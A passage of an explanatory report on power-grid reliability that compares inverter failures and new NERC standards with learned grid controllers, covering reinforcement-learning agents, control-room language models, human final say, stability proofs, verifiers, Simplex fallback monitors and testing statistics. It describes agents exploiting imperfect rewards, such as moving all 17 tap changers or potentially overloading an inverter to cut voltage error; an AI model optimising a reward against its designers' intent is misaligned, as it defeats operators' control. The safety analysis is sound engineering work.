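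The size of the first event doesn't explain the difference. The 2016 event involved a loss of 1,178 MW of solar power, and the 2024 event a loss of about 1,500 MW of demand. The 2024 event occurred on a larger grid and moved the frequency less. Further losses followed both events. The much larger loss of July 2026 came six days after FERC's order, so it cannot have prompted the order.

Existing standards made the drafting easier. Texas RE notes that CLO-002 borrows language from six existing standards on operations and communications. CLO-003 borrows from two, including PRC-028, which NERC wrote for inverter plants. NERC had no equally convenient model for ride-through limits, because a server's power supply and a solar inverter tolerate different disturbances, and it has left those limits until later. Templates shorten only the drafting, so they don't explain why FERC ordered standards after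 two years for data centres and seven for solar.

Political pressure fits that timing better. In October 2025, the US Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider reforms to connect large loads to the transmission system quickly and in an orderly way. FERC's order cites "unprecedented load growth driven by data centers". Solar plants were also multiplying after 2016, but their failures were not tied to a national push to power a fast-growing industry.

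FERC's deadline probably mattered less than it appears to, because NERC had already started the work and had told FERC in March 2026 that it would file by the end of the year. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026) notes that the order made that timetable enforceable. This may have discouraged voters from rejecting the drafts.

Experience with solar probably helped too. PJM's operating committee chair compared the data centres' sensitive settings with those of early inverters, for which PJM had approved only voluntary guidelines in 2019. For data centres, NERC issued a Level 3 alert eight months after its first alert, and it began work on binding standards before it knew whether companies would follow the second alert. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of that experience from the effect of political pressure.

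## What do learned grid controllers do, and how do they differ from inverters?

Engineers chose the settings in the inverters and backup supplies described so far, including the settings that turned out badly. A learned controller's responses come from training instead. Most research systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions on a simulated grid, receives a score called a reward, and is gradually adjusted to increase that reward. The program is usually a neural network, a long calculation whose constants (its parameters) are set during training.

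| What the controller acts on | Time scale | Furthest use with clear evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The switching of one inverter | Ten-thousandths of a second | Laboratory hardware |
| Transformers and other voltage equipment | Seconds to minutes | Prototype in a Chinese control centre |
| Generators, lines and customers' supply | Seconds to minutes | Simulation, partly with real grid data |
| An operator's decisions, through a language model | Seconds | Tests with real grid data |

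A controller can run on live data at three levels of trust. In shadow running, it calculates actions that nobody carries out. In an advisory role, it recommends actions to an operator, who decides whether to take them. In closed loop, its commands reach equipment without a person approving them first. Even in late 2026, clear evidence of a learned controller running a public transmission grid in closed loop is hard to find.

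### Inside one inverter

The fastest learned controllers replace an inverter's inner loop, the calculation that produces the commands for its transistors. In *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built one for a laboratory inverter that supplied its own load. Ten thousand times a second, its neural network reads two voltages, two currents and two voltage errors and issues two voltage commands.

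The network learned in simulation. Its reward fell when the voltage missed its target, when the current exceeded a limit or became too distorted, and when an action increased a combined measure of voltage error and sudden current changes. The trained network had 13,442 parameters, so the researchers trained smaller networks to imitate it. They estimate that the smallest takes 1.1 microseconds per decision on a common control chip, about 1% of the time available.

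They then cut the load resistance from 200 to 50 ohms, which roughly quadruples the current, and compared the small networks with a conventional controller on the same hardware.

| Measurement | Conventional | Learned, 2,687 parameters | Learned, 487 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage distortion | 0.77% | 0.56% | 0.57% |
| Current distortion | 5.41% | 3.26% | 3.38% |
| Remaining voltage error | 0.19% | 0.39% | 0.44% |
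| Imbalance between phases | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.66% |

The learned controllers produced cleaner waves, but their remaining error and imbalance were about twice as large. All the hardware tests changed the load with no grid attached, so they don't show how the controllers handle phase jumps or voltage dips, which caused most of the failures in large solar plants.

Learning can also stop before the inverter goes into service. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Inverter Control* (2024) used reinforcement learning to choose two gains, the constants that determine how strongly a conventional controller reacts to an error. On hardware, a grid-following inverter with these gains synchronised to a grid-forming one and settled after a small spike. Because both gains are visible, an engineer can analyse the controller like any other conventional one. A second network, trained to keep adjusting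 the gains during operation, did not yet fit on a microcontroller that had to finish each calculation in about 42 millionths of a second.

### Voltage across a network

Utilities adjust voltage with equipment such as tap changers, which alter a transformer's turns ratio in steps. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024) trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to operate 17 tap changers on a simulated network with 200 connection points. When the reward did not penalize moving them, the agent moved all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases, although operators prefer to move as few as possible. The number of moves fell after the researchers added a reward for moving fewer tap changers.

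The strongest candidate for live use is a prototype in the control centre of the power company in Jiangsu, a province on China's east coast. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes how it exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes. Within 20 milliseconds, it could work out how to correct voltages and reduce losses without overloading lines. The prototype came from the research group behind Grid Mind, an agent tested on a simulated network with 14 connection points in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019).

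The prototype's reported results come from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. This goes well beyond a test network, but it is unclear whether the prototype's commands ever moved equipment without an operator's approval. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports a newer pilot in the neighbouring province. That system is just as hard to classify, because "adaptive" software is not necessarily learned.

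### Generators, switching and load shedding

After a large loss of supply, a controller may have to change the output of many generators at once. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to do this and tested them with operating data from the East China Grid. The agents decided in under 20 milliseconds. Three of them fixed every frequency problem in the test, but they left lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases. A grid operator would not count those cases as solved, because an overloaded line may disconnect and start a new emergency.

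Other agents relieve overloaded lines by switching, which sends power along different paths and can cost less than paying generators to change their output. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020), Subramanian, Viebahn (of TenneT, a Dutch grid operator) and Tindemans trained a deliberately simple agent on a single scenario. The agent ran a 14-point test grid successfully through 965 of 1,000 simulated weeks. This is impressive after so little training, but at that rate a real grid would fail about once every 29 weeks.

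Later work has not closed the gap. *RL2Grid* (2025) is a set of standard test tasks that researchers built with the French, British and German grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz. It includes safety limits and rules of thumb from the operators. Existing learning methods struggled with the tasks. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews the field and also finds a significant gap between the usual test cases and real grids. In its own experiments, agents did badly when an adversary disrupted the simulated network.

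A more practical example comes from load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting customers to save the rest of the grid. During a violent windstorm in 2022, the grid operator PJM ordered the utility American Electric Power to shed load because of the risk of cascading outages. PJM's tools were designed for one overloaded element and one possible failure at a time, but operators faced 16 transmission outages, 10 possible further failures and several overloads at once.

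Researchers later proposed a method that calculates how much load to shed and uses machine learning to suggest which local lines to disconnect. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) report in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* that tests of the method succeeded. But participants in an internal PJM discussion concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM sent it to a utility.

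### Language models in the control room

A language model can read alarms, procedures and typed questions, which the other controllers cannot. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from the laboratory formerly called NREL, presents eGridGPT, which links an operator's request to forecasts, regulations, risk measures and a digital twin, a simulation that follows the state of the real grid. The slides describe a fully automated combination of the twin and eGridGPT as the "next step". That would automate the analysis, though not necessarily the commands to the grid. Another tool in the slides sorts alarms by priority and by the time left to act.

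*Power system operational reliability evaluation* (2026) tested a narrower tool that checks dispatch operations against written grid rules. It was right 90% of the time on average across several countries' rules and took 5.6 to 7.0 seconds per query. The tests included operating data from Guangdong in southern China. Because the tool gets about one answer in ten wrong, it could prompt an operator to look again, but it could not be the only check.

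Designs for agents that act are at an earlier stage. *Large language model based power dispatch agent* (2026) proposes a framework with modules for perception, planning, memory, reflection and action, and discusses what such an agent might do. Through its Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy is also funding tools to support operators in real time, Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

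### Who should have the final say?

In North America, NERC-certified operators are responsible for control-room decisions. NERC's November 2024 paper on artificial intelligence in system operations says the operator should still have the final input.

PJM still agreed two years later. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," its chief strategy officer wrote after a conference on AI in October 2026 (Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). PJM does use an AI tool to review applications from new power plants, but a mistake in that review delays paperwork.

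ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has been cautious in practice. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses: forecasting the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and finding errors behind unusual market prices with a tool still under development. ERCOT can imagine language models recommending load shedding in an emergency. It attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what a model has done. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December 2026 that ERCOT was working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning, which also doesn't involve real-time control.

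European operators took part in two broader exercises. At a September 2024 meeting of six system operators, including those of Ireland, Denmark and Great Britain, most were still exploring AI for operations (ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024)). *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, published by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, draws on a survey of 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators. CIGRE warns that as people oversee fewer automated decisions, they may understand the effects of those decisions less well. Both exercises are too old to show what European operators think now.

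Utilities' record-keeping is another reason for caution. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. They would therefore have no way to investigate the system's part in a disturbance.

Some grid actions must happen too quickly for a person to approve them. Nobody can approve 10,000 commands a second to an inverter. When South Australian wind farms cut their output within seconds in 2016, operators had no time to discuss a response. Grids already depend on automatic equipment in such cases. Operators decide beforehand that a relay may disconnect customers at 59.5 Hz, and the relay then acts without further approval.

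This objection correctly shows that some device must act without approval, but that device could be a simple relay with a written threshold. A learned controller for fast emergencies therefore has to outperform that relay rather than a human operator.

The need for speed also doesn't justify automating the slower tasks. The Jiangsu prototype took 20 milliseconds to produce a recommendation every five minutes, so an operator would have almost the whole interval to review it. Keeping the operator attentive is harder, because there would be 288 recommendations a day, and someone who has accepted thousands of good ones may stop checking. Approval is most useful when the operator can test a proposal independently, for instance by simulating PJM's load-shedding plan before sending it out.

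### What learned controllers and inverters have in common

Grid operators already deal with sealed inverter models, and a vendor of learned controllers would probably keep its network and training data secret too.

Copies of one trained network would share its flaws and could all fail at once, just as inverters with the same faulty update could. If each copy kept learning at its own site, the copies would come to behave differently, which might prevent a simultaneous failure. But a type test on one copy would then no longer apply to the others.

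Simulation models that don't match the real grid are a problem for inverters and a bigger one for learned controllers. If a planner uses a wrong model, the prediction will be bad, but the inverter will behave as it would have anyway. A learned controller trained on a wrong model learns the wrong behaviour, and testing it on the same model would not reveal the problem because that behaviour works well in the model.

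### Where the resemblance ends

An inverter's designer starts from a written control law, such as the droop formula in IEEE 1547. If a test gives a different output from the formula, the designer can look for the line of code responsible. An engineer can print all 487 parameters of Yang and colleagues' smallest network but cannot tell from them what the network should do at a given voltage. A grid rule can specify the right output for some conditions, but for the rest the engineer has no intended output to compare with the network's.

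A network with fixed parameters can give the same answer every time it receives the same measurements, and the East China agents ran this way during testing. Walter and colleagues attribute the difficulty of explaining AI outputs to the lack of "discrete code that produces deterministic outputs", but the part about determinism is too strong. Even when a network is deterministic, it is still hard to explain why it gives a particular answer and to predict its answer to untested measurements.

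Switching agents have more inputs than inverters, which makes their behavior harder to predict. An inverter's fast controls depend mainly on the voltage and current at its own terminals, while switching agents commonly observe the whole grid. Even with demand and generation fixed, a small network with 20 lines, each in or out of service, has more than a million possible configurations, and a real transmission grid has thousands of lines.

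A learned controller also depends on its training data resembling current conditions. PJM's weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits, and models trained on earlier data no longer fitted. Walter and colleagues note that a model's fit can decline gradually, which makes it hard to know when to retrain the model or switch to a backup. An inverter's voltage threshold doesn't go out of date in this way, although changes in the grid can make a once-stable control loop unstable, as happened at Hornsea One.

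Retraining a learned controller can change its behavior in ways nobody has documented. The Jiangsu design included periodic training after installation. When an inverter manufacturer changes a timer from 10 milliseconds to five seconds, it can list the change and reasonably expect everything else to stay the same. Retraining, however, can alter every parameter in a neural network at once. An agent that learns to handle a new solar plant might also respond differently to a storm a hundred miles away.

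The last difference is that engineers write an inverter's behaviour themselves, whereas with reinforcement learning they write only the reward. Training then finds whatever behaviour scores well, such as moving 17 tap changers when a few would do. Engineers have also designed inverters for the wrong objective. They chose momentary cessation for local safety, and it hurt the wider grid, but they had written that behaviour and could describe it.

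A reward can penalise a controller for exceeding a limit without forbidding it, as the one used by Yang and colleagues does. Theirs subtracts 0.001 times the square of the voltage error, in volts, and 0.00001 times the amount by which the square of the current exceeds the square of its limit, in amperes. If the limit were 10 A, running at about 14 A would incur the same penalty as a voltage error of 1 V, so training could produce a controller that overloads the inverter to prevent a slightly larger voltage error. A conventional inverter's code caps the current whatever the voltage is, and a careful developer would keep that cap outside the learned network.

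### If sealed inverter code is acceptable, why not a sealed network?

Advocates of learned controllers could argue that grid operators have already settled the question. Laboratories and operators judge inverters by their behaviour, which is also what PRC-029-1 regulates, and nobody outside the manufacturer reads the code. A rule about behaviour can apply equally to hand-written code and a neural network. Manufacturers could read their own code and still did not avoid the Blue Cut trips or the hidden limit on repeated dips in South Australia.

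Operators accepted inverters largely on tested behaviour, and planning studies then failed to predict the major losses that followed. That record is a reason to ask for better evidence about inverters. It gives little support for accepting learned controllers, which are harder to understand, on the same basis.

An inverter's manufacturer could also inspect its code. Engineers could trace the Blue Cut frequency trips to one calculation and one timer, and change the timer. The developer of a neural network can reproduce a failure and retrain the network on it, but may not be able to identify what was wrong or whether a similar fault remains. However, inverter manufacturers could not explain all of the Blue Cut trips.

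Hand-written code also makes a limited set of tests more informative. If an inverter follows a proportional rule, correct responses at 60.2 and 60.8 Hz are good evidence that it will respond correctly at 60.5 Hz. The same results from a neural network are not good evidence on their own, because training may have produced an odd response between those frequencies. Hidden counters and timers weaken the inference for inverters too, but an engineer who knows the design knows where to look for them.

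The claim is therefore most convincing for a controller like Yang and colleagues' smallest network, if its parameters stay fixed and conventional protection surrounds it. That network takes six numbers as input and controls one device, and a laboratory could put it through the same voltage dips and phase jumps as any other inverter. Even then, thousands of copies could fail together, as ordinary inverters have. The claim is much weaker for an agent that monitors a whole grid, switches its lines and retrains every few weeks. No inverter has had such broad control, so operators' acceptance of inverters is not a precedent for accepting such an agent.

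## What can be proved or measured about a learned controller?

Engineers cannot tell how a neural network will behave by reading its parameters, but they can gather other evidence. They can restrict the network's design so that a stability proof applies, calculate limits on its output, add a simpler backup controller, or test the network many times. Researchers have tried each approach on simulated grids.

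### Building stability into the network

A stable grid settles down after a disturbance. Engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a number that is calculated from the system's state and behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If it keeps falling whenever the system is away from that point, the system must settle there, much as friction brings a marble to rest at the bottom of a bowl. The proof covers every starting point in a region, so engineers don't have to simulate each one.

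Consider a single generator with a battery beside it. Let ω be the deviation from normal frequency, M the generator's inertia, D its natural damping and u(ω) the power the battery absorbs. If supply and demand otherwise balance, then

M × (rate of change of ω) = −Dω − u(ω)

A suitable Lyapunov function is V = ½Mω², which resembles kinetic energy. Its rate of change is

−Dω² − ω × u(ω)

The first term is negative whenever the frequency is off normal. The second can't be positive if u always has the same sign as ω, that is, if the battery absorbs power when the frequency is high and supplies it when the frequency is low. V then falls to zero and the frequency returns to normal. A network that learned the wrong sign at some frequency could make V rise there.

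A large grid has many machines that exchange power, and after a lasting loss of supply it may settle slightly below normal frequency. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, found a Lyapunov function for this case by adding the energy associated with the angles between machines. They require each controller's output to be zero at normal frequency and to increase monotonically with frequency, up to the equipment's limit.

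The researchers built this condition into the network. Each neuron adds a bend to a graph of output against frequency, and training can move the bends and change the slopes between them. The formula for the slopes never gives a negative value, so even a poorly trained network satisfies the condition.

They trained one network with this restriction and one without it, then simulated both on a New England test grid with 10 generators. Both networks' training scores levelled off, which normally suggests success. But the unrestricted network produced large oscillations when tested, because training had covered only a limited number of disturbances. The restricted network did about 11% better than the best conventional droop controller on a combined measure of frequency deviation and control effort.

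The guarantee holds even if the grid's inertia and layout aren't known exactly. It assumes that lines lose no energy, voltages stay at their normal values, voltage angles at connected points differ by less than 90 degrees, and the controller acts on the true frequency without delay. These assumptions are reasonable after the loss of a power station but poor during a nearby short circuit, when the voltage collapses. A monotone controller would also treat a false frequency reading, like the one in the Blue Cut fire, as if it were true.

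Voltage control needs an extra condition. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, studied solar plants that adjust their reactive power in repeated steps:

new reactive power = old + ε × (target − old)

A neural network sets the target, which must not rise as the voltage rises. The step size ε must also be less than 1 and less than

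2 ÷ (1 + L²X²)

L is the steepest slope of the network's response, and X measures how strongly reactive power changes the voltage.

Suppose a plant with a monotone response has L × X = 3, so the limit on ε is 0.2. If the plant jumps straight to its target each time (ε = 1), it is unstable, and a voltage error of 0.01 per unit can become −0.03, then 0.09, and so on. With ε = 0.1, the response is still monotone but the plant is stable, and the same error shrinks to 0.006 and then 0.0036.

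Earlier designs required a monotone response from every plant separately. Yuan and colleagues let plants share voltage measurements and satisfy the condition together, so one plant can break the rule if others compensate. They simulated 13 controlled solar plants on a 49-point model of the microgrid at the University of California, San Diego. (A microgrid is a small grid that can often run by itself.)

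The researchers' proof uses a linear approximation of the power-flow equations and assumes that sunshine and demand change much more slowly than the controllers act. It shows that voltages settle from any starting point under the approximation, but guarantees this under the real equations only if they start close enough to where they would settle. The researchers left working out how close to future work.

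There are ways to obtain a proof other than requiring a monotone response. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an optimisation program to calculate good responses to many disturbances, then trained a network to imitate them, with a Lyapunov condition as a constraint on the training. The network adjusts the power of wind turbines on a small grid that also has diesel generators.

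The researchers want the controller to keep the grid stable and its frequency within set limits, but their Lyapunov condition covers only stability. In a stable grid, the frequency could still dip far enough to disconnect customers before returning to 60 Hz. The network learns the frequency limits by imitating examples, which it never does perfectly. The researchers report that the frequency stayed "close to" the limits in detailed waveform simulations of a 33-point microgrid when several machines were involved. The stability proof applies to a simplified linear model with four variables.

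### Checking a whole range of inputs at once

Engineers can also train a network freely and check it afterwards. They write down a property, such as "the command never exceeds 1.5 MW", and a program called a verifier tries to prove it for every input in a range.

Suppose a tiny network controls a battery. Its input x is a scaled measure of how far the frequency has fallen, from −1 to 1. It has two neurons:

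a = the larger of 0 and x + 1

b = the larger of 0 and x

The command is a − b, in megawatts. The inputs −1, 0 and 1 give commands of 0, 1 and 1 MW, but these three tests don't prove what the command will be for inputs between them.

The simplest method tracks the range of each neuron separately. Here a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1, so the command must lie between −1 and 2 MW. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the 1.5 MW limit. A command of 2 MW would require x to be 1 for the first neuron and at most 0 for the second, which is impossible.

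A better method keeps track of how a and b depend on x. Over the whole range, a equals x + 1 and b is at least x, so the command is at most (x + 1) − x = 1 MW. This proves the upper limit for infinitely many inputs. For the lower limit, b is at most (x + 1) ÷ 2, so the command is at least (x + 1) ÷ 2, which is never negative over this range. The battery therefore always receives a command between 0 and 1 MW.

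Large networks contain thousands of such bends, and the straight-line bounds become loose. Verifiers then split the range and treat each part separately. In the example, b equals 0 when x is negative and b equals x when x is positive, so splitting the range at zero removes the approximation.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading verifier combines these steps. It first searches for an input that breaks the property, since one counterexample is enough to disprove it. If it finds none, it calculates quick bounds. If those are too loose, it splits the problem into parts and processes tens of thousands of them at once on graphics processors. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

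The battery example is open-loop verification, because it checks the network by itself. In closed-loop verification, the network controls a system whose response changes the network's next input. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a tool, CORA, that can do both. The competition also includes open-loop problems, such as classifying noisy images.

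A closed-loop proof can use a Lyapunov function too. The engineer gives the verifier the network, the equations of the grid and a candidate function, and the verifier tries to prove that the function decreases at the next step from every state in a region. The network need not be monotone, but the calculation becomes harder as the number of variables grows. Splitting each variable's range in half divides the region into 1,024 parts with 10 variables and about 10^30 with 100. Verifiers avoid most of this work by splitting only where it helps.

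Training can make a controller easier to verify. Li and colleagues report that, in one test on a simulated drone, a controller trained with the verifier's bounds took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

Researchers have verified neural networks for power grid problems with hundreds of connection points. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) used test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 such points, and neural networks with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons each. These networks choose economical operating points for generators or predict the resulting voltages, so they are planning tools rather than fast controllers.

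The researchers let every load vary between 60% and 100% of its normal value. They compared the worst violation of a grid limit in 5,000 random tests with a certified ceiling, a value that the verifier proved no input could exceed. They also trained a second version of each network with a penalty for high ceilings. These are the results for the networks that predict voltages on the 793-point grid:

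| Largest violation, per unit | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Generator power, random tests | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Generator power, certified ceiling | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Voltage, random tests | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Voltage, certified ceiling | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The true worst case lies somewhere between the test result and the ceiling. Random tests can miss rare, severe violations, as Giraud and colleagues stress, but the gap in the table doesn't show how much the tests missed, because the ceilings are loose. The researchers limited the search to 300 seconds on the larger grids, and they attribute the enormous ceilings for generator power mainly to this limit and to the approximations.

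They also describe this as the first complete verification of all the operating limits for networks of this kind, meaning that they obtained a ceiling for every limit. Many of the ceilings still allow violations. They more or less concede that a voltage ceiling 0.35 per unit beyond the limit would be unacceptable on a real grid. On the 57-point grid, however, the penalty lowered the ceiling for line overloads to zero, which proves that the network never overloads a line within the range studied.

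Narrowing the range of loads also helped, removing almost all of the certified violations for the networks that choose generator settings. A developer might therefore be able to prove that a controller is safe in ordinary conditions but unable to prove it for extreme ones.

A verifier can also prove only the properties that someone has written down. Nobody would have used a verifier to check for a limit on repeated voltage dips without already suspecting that such a limit existed.

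### A simpler controller in reserve

If a proof covers only ordinary conditions, another controller has to take over outside them. The usual arrangement, called a Simplex architecture, consists of the learned controller, a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aviation safety system whose fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

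The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system within its limits. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback can do this from that state onward. A common rule is to switch when the state is no farther from the edge of the recoverable region than it could move before the monitor's next check.

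Suppose a microgrid's frequency must stay above 59.5 Hz, and the fallback can ensure this if it takes over at 59.7 Hz or higher. The frequency can fall by at most 1 Hz per second and the monitor checks it every 0.05 seconds, so it could fall 0.05 Hz between checks. The monitor should therefore switch as soon as the frequency drops below 59.75 Hz. (A real monitor would need to consider more than frequency. A nearly empty battery, for instance, can't rescue a grid that a full one could.)

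If these figures are right, the microgrid stays within its limits whatever the learned controller does. The method is attractive because nobody has to understand the neural network. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested it with a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning. They derived the switching rule from a barrier certificate, a mathematical function marking a boundary that the system cannot cross while the fallback is in control. On an industry-standard real-time simulator, the microgrid stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the neural controller.

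The fallback can be hard to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that checks during operation can replace verifying the fallback in advance. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

Another problem is when to switch back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the traditional design the fallback keeps control permanently, so one alarm ends the benefit of the learned controller. Their version can return control to the network and retrain it during operation to correct the unsafe behaviour. Retraining might make the network safer, but any earlier tests would have been run on a different controller. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking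 Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also lets the monitor return control once the system is safe and stable.

Switching from a learned controller to its fallback can itself disturb the grid. Suppose a battery is supplying 40 MW under the learned controller when the monitor switches it to a fallback that supplies only 10 MW. The grid loses 30 MW at once. If the same voltage dip causes 100 identical plants to switch together, the grid loses 3,000 MW, more than western planners normally prepared for.

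When conditions improve, all 100 monitors can return control and make the output jump by 3,000 MW. This new disturbance may trigger the monitors again. Switching between two controllers at the wrong moments can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

Engineers can require a minimum time between switches, which prevents rapid alternation. They can also blend one controller's commands into the other's, but this delays the fallback. If the blend in the microgrid example took 0.2 seconds and the fallback had no useful effect until the blend finished, the frequency could fall another 0.2 Hz. The monitor would then have to start switching at 59.95 Hz, which leaves the learned controller little room to act.

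The choice of fallback matters just as much, because a suitable fallback for a grid usually has to keep supplying power. Shutting down is safe for many machines and would protect a battery's hardware, but disconnecting every battery during a fault would recreate the failure that ride-through rules exist to prevent.

### How many clean faults are enough?

Testing requires no access to the network and no theory of how it works. If a controller fails in a fraction p of faults, the chance that it survives n independent faults is

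(1 − p)^n

After n faults without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance equal to 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large n the bound is approximately

3 ÷ n

To show that a controller fails in fewer than one in 1,000 faults, a plant therefore needs to record about 3,000 faults without a controller failure. At 15 faults a year, that takes 200 years. If the controller fails once, the plant needs about 4,700 faults, which takes more than 300 years.

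Retraining makes this worse, because the count returns to zero unless the developer can show that the relevant behaviour has not changed. A network retrained every month would encounter only one or two faults per version.

Laboratory tests are much faster. A hardware-in-the-loop rig could apply 3,000 ten-second faults in less than nine hours. But the formula then gives the failure rate for the rig's faults, which may not resemble faults on the real grid.

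### Why can't a fleet share the testing?

If 200 plants used the same controller and each experienced 15 faults a year, they would together record 3,000 faults in one year rather than 200. But the formula applies only to independent trials, and copies of one controller are not independent.

Suppose every grid fault reaches 100 plants of 50 MW, and each plant fails in 1% of faults. On average, one plant fails per fault, so the mean loss is 50 MW. This mean is the same whether the plants fail independently or because of a shared flaw, but a shared flaw makes large losses much more likely.

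| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss per fault | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Chance of losing more than 250 MW | About 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of losing all 5,000 MW | 1 in 10^200 | 1 in 100 |

At 15 faults a year, a shared flaw would make the grid lose all 5,000 MW about once every seven years, whereas independent failures would never take out the whole fleet. A grid operator could not distinguish the two cases from each plant's failure rate or the mean loss alone.

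A year without failures would not rule out the shared flaw either. If the flaw has a 1% chance of causing a failure at each fault, a fleet that sees 15 faults in a year has a 0.99^15, or 86%, chance of getting through that year without a failure. It would then probably lose all its units at once in some later year.

The same reasoning applies to the 200 plants with 3,000 clean records. If all of them went through the same 15 faults and would have failed together, the records amount to only 15 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 18%, not 0.1%. (For so few trials, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3 ÷ n.)

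Real fleets lie between these extremes. Plants at different places experience different voltages during the same fault, so their records cover somewhat different parts of the controller's behaviour, and each fault affects only some of the plants. Pooled records therefore provide more evidence than one plant's record, but how much more depends on how similar the plants and faults are. That is difficult to estimate before a common-cause failure has happened.

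### Searching for the worst case

Most random tests cover conditions the controller handles easily. Suppose a controller fails only when the voltage falls to between 0.612 and 0.613 per unit. Testers who run 1,000 tests at random voltages between 0 and 1 per unit have a 37% chance of missing the flaw.

A search uses each result to choose the next test. For example, the first stage of the verifier that Li and colleagues describe starts from many inputs, calculates how close each comes to violating the property, and moves each one in the direction that reduces that margin. If the controller's performance worsens gradually near 0.612 per unit, such a search could find the flaw in far fewer attempts than random testing.

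It works less well for sudden failures. The turbines in South Australia rode through each dip normally until their counters reached the limit, so the earlier results showed no sign of the failure that a search could follow. Testers would have had to include long sequences of dips in the search and let it vary their number and timing.

A search for failures also can't replace random testing, because it gives no failure rate. It targets bad conditions, so ten failures in a search may come from conditions that occur once a century. A search that finds no failures may have missed the conditions that cause them. Random tests drawn from realistic conditions estimate how often a controller fails, though a search gives a better idea of how badly it can fail.

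### What if the simulator is wrong?

Most of this evidence depends on a model of the grid. A Lyapunov proof applies to the model's equations, and a closed-loop verifier uses the same kind of equations. Engineers calculate the fallback's recoverable region from a model, and nearly all large test programmes run in simulation.

In the microgrid example, the monitor switches to the fallback below 59.75 Hz because the model assumes that frequency falls by at most 1 Hz per second. If the real frequency can fall at 2 Hz per second, it could be just above 59.75 Hz at one check and 59.65 Hz at the next, too low for the fallback to rescue the system. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but it would no longer guarantee the microgrid's safety.

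Such errors are common in grid models, as NERC found when it compared owners' models with field settings. A simulator built from those models would give a learned controller the wrong responses from neighbouring plants during a fault. A search for worst cases might exploit such an error and find failures that could not happen on the real grid.

Engineers can allow for errors whose size they know. Li and colleagues show how to prove that a system stays within a safe region despite any disturbance below a stated limit. Yuan and colleagues prove that small errors in measurements or in the grid model cause only limited deviations in voltage. In the microgrid example, the engineer could assume a fall of 2 Hz per second and accept an earlier switch.

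Such allowances don't help if the model omits the relevant behaviour. Adjusting the planning models' parameters would not have revealed the false frequency readings during the Blue Cut fire. An allowance of 0.1 Hz for measurement error would not have covered an error of more than 3 Hz.

Two kinds of evidence need no grid model. One is a proof that the neural network's output stays within a bound, such as the proof that the tiny battery controller never commands more than 1 MW. This holds on any grid, provided the installed software matches the network the verifier checked, but it doesn't show whether the command is the right one. The other is a record of how the controller responds to real faults, which tests it on the actual grid but accumulates very slowly.

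## What should approval of a learned grid controller require?

Proofs and test records protect the grid only if someone can demand them and reject a controller that lacks them. In the United States, NERC's standards apply to grid equipment regardless of how developers produced its software, so several would already cover a learned controller, but none of them addresses training or retraining.

### Which American rules would already catch one?

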